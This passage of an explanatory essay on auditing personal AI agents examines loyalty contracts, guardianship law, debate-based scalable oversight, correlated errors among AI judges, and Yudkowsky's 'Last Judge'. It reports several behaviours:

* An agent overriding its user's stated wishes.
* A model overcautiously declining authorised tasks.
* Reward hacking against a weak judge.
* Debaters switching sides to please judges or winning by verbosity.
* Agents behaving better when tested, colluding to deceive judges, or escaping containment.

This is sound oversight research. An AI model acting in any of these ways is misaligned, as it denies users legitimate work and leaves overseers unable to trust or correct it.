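Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill doesn't specify who pays when an agent misreads an instruction, for example when a request for "a good hotel in New York" leads to a much more expensive booking than the user expected. Tech Policy Press points out that several conditions the bill relies on, such as privacy and security protections for agents' dealings with platforms, are not yet in place. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, a member of Congress will have to reintroduce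 it.

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices. Genasci Smith and colleagues found that its AI cases had mostly concerned exaggerated marketing, and they consider it unclear how the agency will treat an agent that favours its vendor. *Meta’s Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing*, by a lawyer at the privacy group EPIC, says the idea that current agents have a duty to work in their user's best interest is far from reality.

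### Promising loyalty by contract

Vendors could accept such duties without waiting for a law. Stanford and Consumer Reports, a US consumer organisation, encourage this through a project called Loyal Agents. Consumer Reports' *Building Trusted AI Agents for Consumers* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Visa among the participants in one of the project's workshops.

In *Loyal Agent Evals*, Greenwood (2026) reviewed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok and found that none expressly accepted a duty of loyalty. The terms mostly placed the risk of relying on the AI on the user, and paying for a better subscription generally did not change this. By contrast, software companies that serve law firms often agree to act as a firm's confidential agent, because the firm could otherwise lose the legal protection for its communications with clients. Greenwood takes this as evidence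 that vendors accept duties when customers insist on them. But consumers have much less bargaining power than law firms, and even Consumer Reports disclaims any fiduciary relationship in its user agreement.

Greenwood proposes a contract that defines loyalty as behaviour someone can check, such as never letting a seller's payment influence a recommendation without disclosing it. He gave such a contract to GPT-4o mini, an old and inexpensive OpenAI model, and tested it on 47 scenarios. An AI judge passed 33 of its 40 answers in consumer cases and all 7 in business cases. The model failed mainly by being too cautious and declining tasks that the user had authorised. Only three of the scenarios tested whether a seller's payment would sway the model, so the experiment provides little evidence about loyalty when money is involved. The contract itself is more useful, because Joan could point to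 a specific promise that the vendor had broken.

### Guardianship as a precedent

Courts already supervise people who make decisions based on someone else's presumed wishes. When an adult can no longer make decisions, a court can appoint a guardian. Under a model law drafted for US states in 2017, the guardian should make the decision the adult would make if able, unless this would unreasonably harm the adult. This standard is called substituted judgment. The guardian considers the adult's past and present instructions, opinions and values, and turns to the adult's best interests only if these do not show what the adult would decide.

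A guardian gets this power only after a court has found that the person cannot decide for herself. Under England's Mental Capacity Act 2005, an unwise decision does not prove that someone lacks capacity. Accepting nine dinners out of eleven may be unwise, but it gives nobody the right to take over Joan's social life, and a court would not have given a guardian the power her agent assumed.

Courts have also disagreed about how much evidence a presumed wish requires. In 1990 the US Supreme Court allowed Missouri to require clear and convincing evidence before Nancy Cruzan's parents could have her feeding tube removed. Missouri's courts had found her earlier remarks to a housemate too unreliable. In 1977 a Massachusetts court used substituted judgment for Joseph Saikewicz, a 67-year-old man with a severe intellectual disability who had never been able to form a view on chemotherapy. The court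 tried to work out what he would choose if he could understand his situation, counting his actual inability to understand it as part of that situation. Critics regard this as a fiction that presents the judges' view of his welfare as his own choice. A vendor that claims to know Joan's deeper wishes from three postponed meetings risks doing the same, with much less excuse because it can ask her.

Guardians usually have to report to the court, often once a year, but this has not always prevented abuse. In 2010 the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, examined 20 cases in which guardians had stolen or improperly obtained a total of $5.4 million from 158 people. In 12 of the cases, the courts had failed to oversee the guardian after the appointment. Investigators chose these cases because something had gone wrong, so they don't show how common abuse is, but they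 do show that requiring reports is not enough if nobody checks them. Honest guardians will also make mistakes, since relatives often misjudge patients' wishes.

An agent could report more often and in more detail than a guardian. Every month, Joan could receive a list of each time her agent acted on a prediction that went against her words or habits, with the agent's evidence and any payment to the vendor. Software outside the agent's control should compile the list from the action log, since an agent that misunderstood her might also leave out cases that belong on it. Unlike many people under guardianship, Joan could read the report and object to it herself.

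Guardians also generally need a court's approval before using the person's money in a deal that benefits themselves. A hotel commission is a much smaller conflict of interest, and Joan could approve it herself.

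## When the agent understands more than the people checking it

A monthly report protects Joan only if she can tell which of its entries are wrong. This will get harder as agents improve, because three gaps may open between her and her agent.

One reason the agent may understand more than its principal is that it may know more facts. For example, it might have noticed that she mentioned a headache after six of her last eight late dinners, which she has forgotten. It can narrow this gap by showing her the messages, but she can't read everything it has read, so she has to trust it to choose fairly what to show her.

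The agent may also reason in ways she can't follow. Suppose it uses hundreds of small signals, such as how quickly she answers messages and when she orders groceries, to predict that she would regret the dinner. She could confirm every signal and still not know whether they support the conclusion.

Finally, the agent may be better at arguing than she is at judging arguments. If it could have convinced her just as easily that she needed company on Thursday, her agreement that she needs rest is no evidence that she does.

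| Check | The agent knows more facts | She can't follow its reasoning | It can out-argue her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joan agrees with a claim | Useful once she has seen the evidence | Weak | Almost worthless |
| The agent explains itself | Useful | Weak | Possibly misleading |
| Counterfactual replay | Works | Works | Works |
| Veto | Works, with more mistaken refusals | Works, with more mistaken refusals | Fails if the agent talks her out of using it |
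| Spending limits, reversible steps | Work | Work | Work if she can't lift them on the spot |
| Ban on undisclosed commissions | Works | Works | Works |

Replays still work well when the agent understands more than the people checking it, because they measure what the agent does and nobody has to follow its reasons. However, an agent that recognised a replay might behave better during it. Enforcing a ban on undisclosed commissions requires only someone who can see the vendor's payments. A binding veto becomes more important as the gap in understanding widens, because a better-informed agent is more likely to pass the point, p = 1 − e, at which it would no longer choose to defer to Joan.

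Joan can protect her limits from a persuasive agent by setting them in advance and delaying any loosening by a day. The limits should also cover totals, since an agent could keep every hotel under $150 and still book thirty nights. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) develops a more flexible restraint, a protocol with formal guarantees that keeps an agent cautious while it is in use.

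Limits contain the damage from a wrong prediction, but they don't help Joan find out whether the prediction is wrong. The main proposal for helping people check predictions is to give them an AI of their own.

### Adding an opponent

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising systems more capable than the supervisor. In an encouraging early result, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) found that people who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better on the test tasks than the assistant alone or people without help.

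When Joan asks her agent why it declined the dinner, it defends its own decision and she judges whether to believe it. Researchers call this arrangement a consultancy, in which one expert argues for one answer and a judge asks questions. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), people who use AI are often in this position. In earlier experiments, judges did worse with a consultant who argued for the wrong answer half the time than with a debate. Many of the errors people made with human consultants arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

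Debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, adds an opponent. For Joan's dinner it could work like this:

1. Someone states the claim and its opposite precisely. One side is "With the facts in front of her and an hour to think, Joan would have stayed at home on Thursday," and the other is that she would have gone.
2. Two copies of the same model each take a side, so that neither is the more skilful debater.
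3. Both write a short argument without seeing the other's.
4. Each reads what the other wrote and replies, for two more rounds.
5. A judge, who could be Joan or an outside reviewer, picks a side and says how sure she is.
6. If a developer is using the debate for training, the winner receives the reward.

Debate relies on the hope that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie. When one debater says that Joan postponed three meetings after late dinners, the other has a strong incentive to look for her message about the train strike. Joan then has to read one message instead of three years of them. An opponent can also narrow the second gap by pointing to a single weak step in a long argument. It is less clear that debate helps with the third, because the judge may simply side with the more brilliant debater.

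*Confirmation bias* (2025) lists several related methods. In self-critique, a model looks for flaws in its own answer. In recursive reward modelling, models that have learned to predict human preferences give feedback to stronger models, which then help train even stronger ones. Recursive reward modelling would be risky for claims about Joan, because a mistake in the first model of her preferences could carry over to every later model.

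### Results on questions with known answers

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report the newest experiment with human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 questions, each with a true and a false answer, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated the questions in three turns of up to 100 words each. The judges were not experts, and about half began with a false belief about the general topic.

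Reading a debate between two opposing experts raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single expert consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance. This is a problem for the usual arrangement, in which the agent explains itself without an opponent and Joan decides. But even judges who had read a debate were wrong more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

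Combining several judges' answers, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss the question after the debate did not help. Judges who were at least 85% sure were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of answers met that standard. A reviewer of Joan's agent could act on confident verdicts and leave the rest to Joan.

AI judges started from much higher accuracy, and debate had mixed effects on them. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop may have been due to chance. In another condition, Carro and colleagues first gave the judges a false belief about the topic, and Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after it. An AI auditor could have the same problem if it reads the agent's memory entries first, because it then starts with the agent's beliefs about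 Joan. It would be safer to show it her messages before the agent's conclusions.

The persuasion gap could grow fastest during training, because a model rewarded whenever a judge approves will learn what the judge approves of. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on maths problems with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. When the model had to debate a critic, its accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and then held steady. A model trained on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate made up about 45% of the difference between that result and the peak without a critic.

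When critics could write as much as they liked, they learned to win almost every time by writing at length, until the team limited their criticisms to 150 words or fewer. Kenton and colleagues could detect the fall in accuracy only because maths problems have known answers. A vendor that trained an agent on whether people accept its account of their deeper wishes would see approval rise, but would have no known answers to check those accounts against.

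### As the gap widens

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight fares when the overseer is weaker than the system it oversees. They treated oversight as a game between a Guard and a Houdini, who tries to get past it, and rated language models in both roles with the Elo system from chess. If E_G and E_H are their ratings in a particular game, the Guard wins with probability

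p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G) / 400))

Equal players each win half the time, and a Guard 400 points behind wins one match in eleven. But a model with 400 points more general ability may have a larger or smaller advantage in a particular game, so the team also measured how skill in each role rises with general ability.

They then considered a chain in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks a stronger one, and so on. Every check has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Two checks that each succeed 80% of the time both succeed only 64% of the time. For a 400-point gap in general capability, the estimated chance of success was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for a party game about finding a hidden enemy, 10.0% for spotting sabotaged computer code and 9.4% for containing a simulated AI that tries to escape. The rates were lower for stronger systems.

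Debate leads partly because a judge who guesses between two sides is right half the time. The trend is more encouraging, since on most of the question sets more capable models were better judges, but more capable debaters were no better at fooling them. With sabotaged code, extra ability helped the attacker more, though mainly in making sabotage that worked rather than in hiding it.

The Guards in these games were AI models, which can be replaced with newer ones, but Joan's ability to judge an argument about her life will be much the same in five years. Engels and colleagues also assume that debaters really oppose each other, and warn that advanced agents might cooperate to deceive the judge.

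### Claims with no answer key

At least one study has tested debate on questions whose answers nobody can check. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) used 145 moral dilemmas and contested questions. Before each debate, the researchers told a model about a judge whose opinions conflicted with its own and let it choose a side. Models often switched to the side the judge would prefer. When the debaters took turns, the second speaker usually had an advantage. The AI judge picked the same side in 78% to 86% of repetitions, whoever was arguing, so its own opinions probably had a large influence on its verdicts.

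One hopeful sign was that models won more often when they argued for their stated beliefs, as one would expect if lying is harder. But when another AI judge compared single arguments out of context, it preferred those that went against the model's beliefs. No one could tell in either case whether the better side had won.

Joan's claim is also hard to test by debate. Debate relies on one side being wrong, but if she has no settled view about free evenings, both debaters could be honest and well informed. If she is also the judge, the debate may create the preference it was supposed to reveal.

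Debate should still help with the parts of the claim that someone can check, such as why Joan postponed the meetings, but it can't settle what she would want after years of reflection. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* gives a more formal reason for treating that question differently. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. An auditor could estimate both rates for claims about Joan's calendar by planting false ones. But no claim about her deepest wishes is known to be false, so the auditor can't estimate how often a check would pass a false one. Judges should therefore be able to answer "unsettled", and the agent should treat that answer as a reason to ask Joan instead of acting.

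### Auditors that make the same mistakes

If one AI auditor is unreliable, an obvious remedy is to use ten. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, show how little this may add. They had ten AI judges compare pairs of answers whose correct ranking was known and measured ρ, the average correlation between the judges' errors. The number of independent judges that would provide the same amount of evidence is

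n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With n = 10 and ρ = 0.206, this is 10 / 2.85, or about 3.5.

The strongest models shared more of their mistakes. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies, and each was right on 91% to 93% of one set of questions. Yet the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. This weakens the case for a second agent from another vendor.

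Other studies have also found that language models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with 33% by chance. The more accurate the models were, the more often their wrong answers matched. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more similar as models improve, and warns that they are becoming harder for people to spot at the same time. Using a different kind of system may not help much, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and specialised decision models share errors too.

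*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) models the consequence. Suppose that a share γ of faults is invisible to every auditor built on the same components as the agent, and that each auditor independently misses a share q of the rest. With k auditors, the share of faults that escapes is

γ + (1 − γ)qᵏ

If γ is 10% and q is 30%, one auditor misses 37% of faults, three miss about 12%, and ten miss just over 10%. Adding more auditors of the same kind cannot bring the miss rate below 10%.

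In Joan's case, both AI debaters could wrongly assume that tired people are better off at home. They might argue brilliantly about whether she is tired, but neither would ask whether she might still want to see her friend, a question the friend would probably think of at once.

Auditors can reduce the problem by mixing strong and weak models. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to six leading ones, the panel's effective size doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was less accurate (91.5%) than that of the three leading models from different companies (93.3%).

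AI judges should also vote before they discuss a question. In the 2026 debate experiment, when three copies of one model discussed a question, judges in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for those in the majority. Minority judges switched somewhat more often when they were correct than when they were incorrect. Discussion improved accuracy only in panels of seven judges drawn from different models.

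### A last judge

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) raises a much larger version of Joan's problem. It proposes that an extremely powerful AI should do what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown up further together, to the extent that people's wishes would then agree. Arbital's later statement of the idea, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, recommends it only to developers who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with such a complicated target. The objections to ideal advisers also apply to this proposal, and here they concern everyone at once.

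Since the prediction might be wrong, Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome before the AI acted. The judge could only approve or reject it, because anyone who could edit the outcome would be ruling everybody else. Repeated refusals would also let the judge steer the outcome, so he suggested allowing about three attempts, which gives the developers log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future.

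Joan needs no such restriction, since she is entitled to steer her own life. But the argument applies to anyone else who reviews predictions about her. If the vendor's reviewer could rewrite a conclusion about Joan's deeper wishes, and not only block it, the reviewer's own idea of a good life might end up in her preference model.

A last judge can reject what is right. Yudkowsky imagined someone from the America of 1800 seeing the America of 2000, and thought that even most abolitionists would have recoiled at interracial marriage. Similarly, Joan at 30 might be appalled by a life she would love at 50. This hardly matters for a single dinner, but it would matter for a decision such as moving abroad.

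The judge can also accept something that is wrong. *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, a post on LessWrong, discusses a version in which a prediction of what some person would say after reflection controls the off switch. Designers might launch a plan they barely understand because they trust the judge to catch any mistake. If the judge kept refusing, they might assume it was faulty and disable it, especially if a rival was about to launch something worse.

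The post's most interesting objection is that the judge and the plan may depend on the same mistaken method of prediction. If designers require the predicted judge to approve of the method that produced it, they will tend to select judges who can't see the method's flaws. A personal agent would make the same mistake if it used its own model of a reflective Joan to confirm its predictions about her. The real Joan has to be the final judge, however poor her judgement is.

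### Predictions that she can check

A simpler course is to make less ambitious predictions about what a person would want. Yudkowsky ranked such predictions by distance. At a short distance, the person would readily agree once someone explained the reasoning. At a medium distance, she would agree only after long education and argument, and at a long distance, she would find the conclusion incomprehensible. He thought people helping their friends should stay at the short distance, because they predict unreliably and are too fond of meddling. If a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept her decision.

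He did not apply this rule to superintelligent AI, which he thought called for different precautions. But his reasons for it apply at least as well to a vendor's agent as to a friend. He also thought distant predictions should count more as warnings than as instructions. An agent that expects Joan to regret something in ten years could therefore tell her so, but should not act on that prediction for her.

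The rule is weak if the agent is very persuasive, because she might then "readily agree" to almost anything. It would be fairer to show her the evidence without the agent's argument, or to have another model argue the opposite case.

A related idea, associated with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, is to aim at what someone would want after a short period of reflection instead of a long one. For Joan, the agent might predict what she would say on Wednesday evening after ten minutes with her calendar. The great advantage is that Joan can check these predictions. If the agent makes 300 of them a year, she could pick 30 at random, spend ten minutes on each and compare her answers with the agent's. If it was right 27 times, its true accuracy would probably be between about 73% and 98%. That estimate is rough, but no one could make one nearly as good for predictions of what she would want after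 years of thought.

Short reflection will miss some things. Ten minutes may be enough for her to decide about one dinner, but not to notice that she has become lonely over two years of sensible refusals. She could set aside an afternoon every few months to review the refusals as a whole, ideally with a friend who knew her before she had an agent.

### Guardian angels

Another answer is to give each person an AI that acts on their behalf. *Guardian Angels* (2026), by the writer Gwern Branwen, proposes a model trained to share a person's personality, values and preferences. It would learn from their messages and notes, ask when it was unsure, and update its weights after each answer to avoid repeating mistakes. Over time, it should need to ask only a few hard questions a day. It would also screen incoming messages for manipulation, which might help Joan against a persuasive agent working for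 somebody else.

The proposal deals directly with commercial steering. The developer should not optimise the model for engagement, early profit or inoffensiveness, and only the principal would judge whether it understood her. But that also makes the model hard to audit. Joan's preferences would be stored largely in its weights, where she can't read them, and an outsider would have no standard to test them against. Branwen hopes for output that makes the principal think, "that is what I would have said—but better." Somebody has to decide what counts as better, which brings back the problem of reflective preferences. Joan's approval would not be enough to decide that if the model could argue better than she can.

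It is also unclear whether such a model would work. Branwen complains that current chatbots imitate him badly even though they have access to millions of words of his writing, and he blames the way companies train them. He was still exploring a first prototype in the summer of 2026. He is also founding a company to sell the product, and suggests that designers aim for a system costing more than $1,000 a month, which would exclude most people at first.

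Joan might not keep the model at home, either. *Guardian Angels* warns against running it on one's own computer, because few people want to maintain a server and thieves or relatives could get at the model. Branwen expects it to run on tamper-proof machines in the cloud, with encrypted connections and a way for the principal to verify what the machine is running. Joan would control the model without possessing the hardware, and would still depend on the company that supplied both. Branwen says that guardian angels cannot solve the larger problem of aligning AI.

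### Whether auditing tools keep pace

Optimists can point out that the advances that improve agents also improve auditors. A model that can find a pattern in three years of Joan's messages can also find the message that refutes it, and pointing out one error is usually easier than building an argument. The experiments offer some support. More capable models judged debates better, and when Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge further, an extra round of debate made up for it. Tools for reading activations have also advanced from guessing a user's age to roughly describing what a model assumes about the user.

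Better auditors may not solve this problem. They produce better arguments, but Joan still has to choose between them, and human judges of debates between strong models were right only 58% of the time. The auditors' errors are also becoming more like the agent's, so their agreement will look more reassuring but be weaker evidence that the agent is right. Progress on questions with known answers may not carry over to questions about reflective preferences, which matter most here, and no score would show whether auditing tools had stopped improving on them.

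The optimists are probably right about facts, payments and short-term predictions, where auditors can measure their own performance. Auditors could regularly plant false entries and hidden commissions in test accounts, and vendors could let an agent keep its wider permissions only as long as the auditing tools find most of them. Predictions about what someone would want after long reflection have no such test, so better tools alone would not justify letting an agent act on them.
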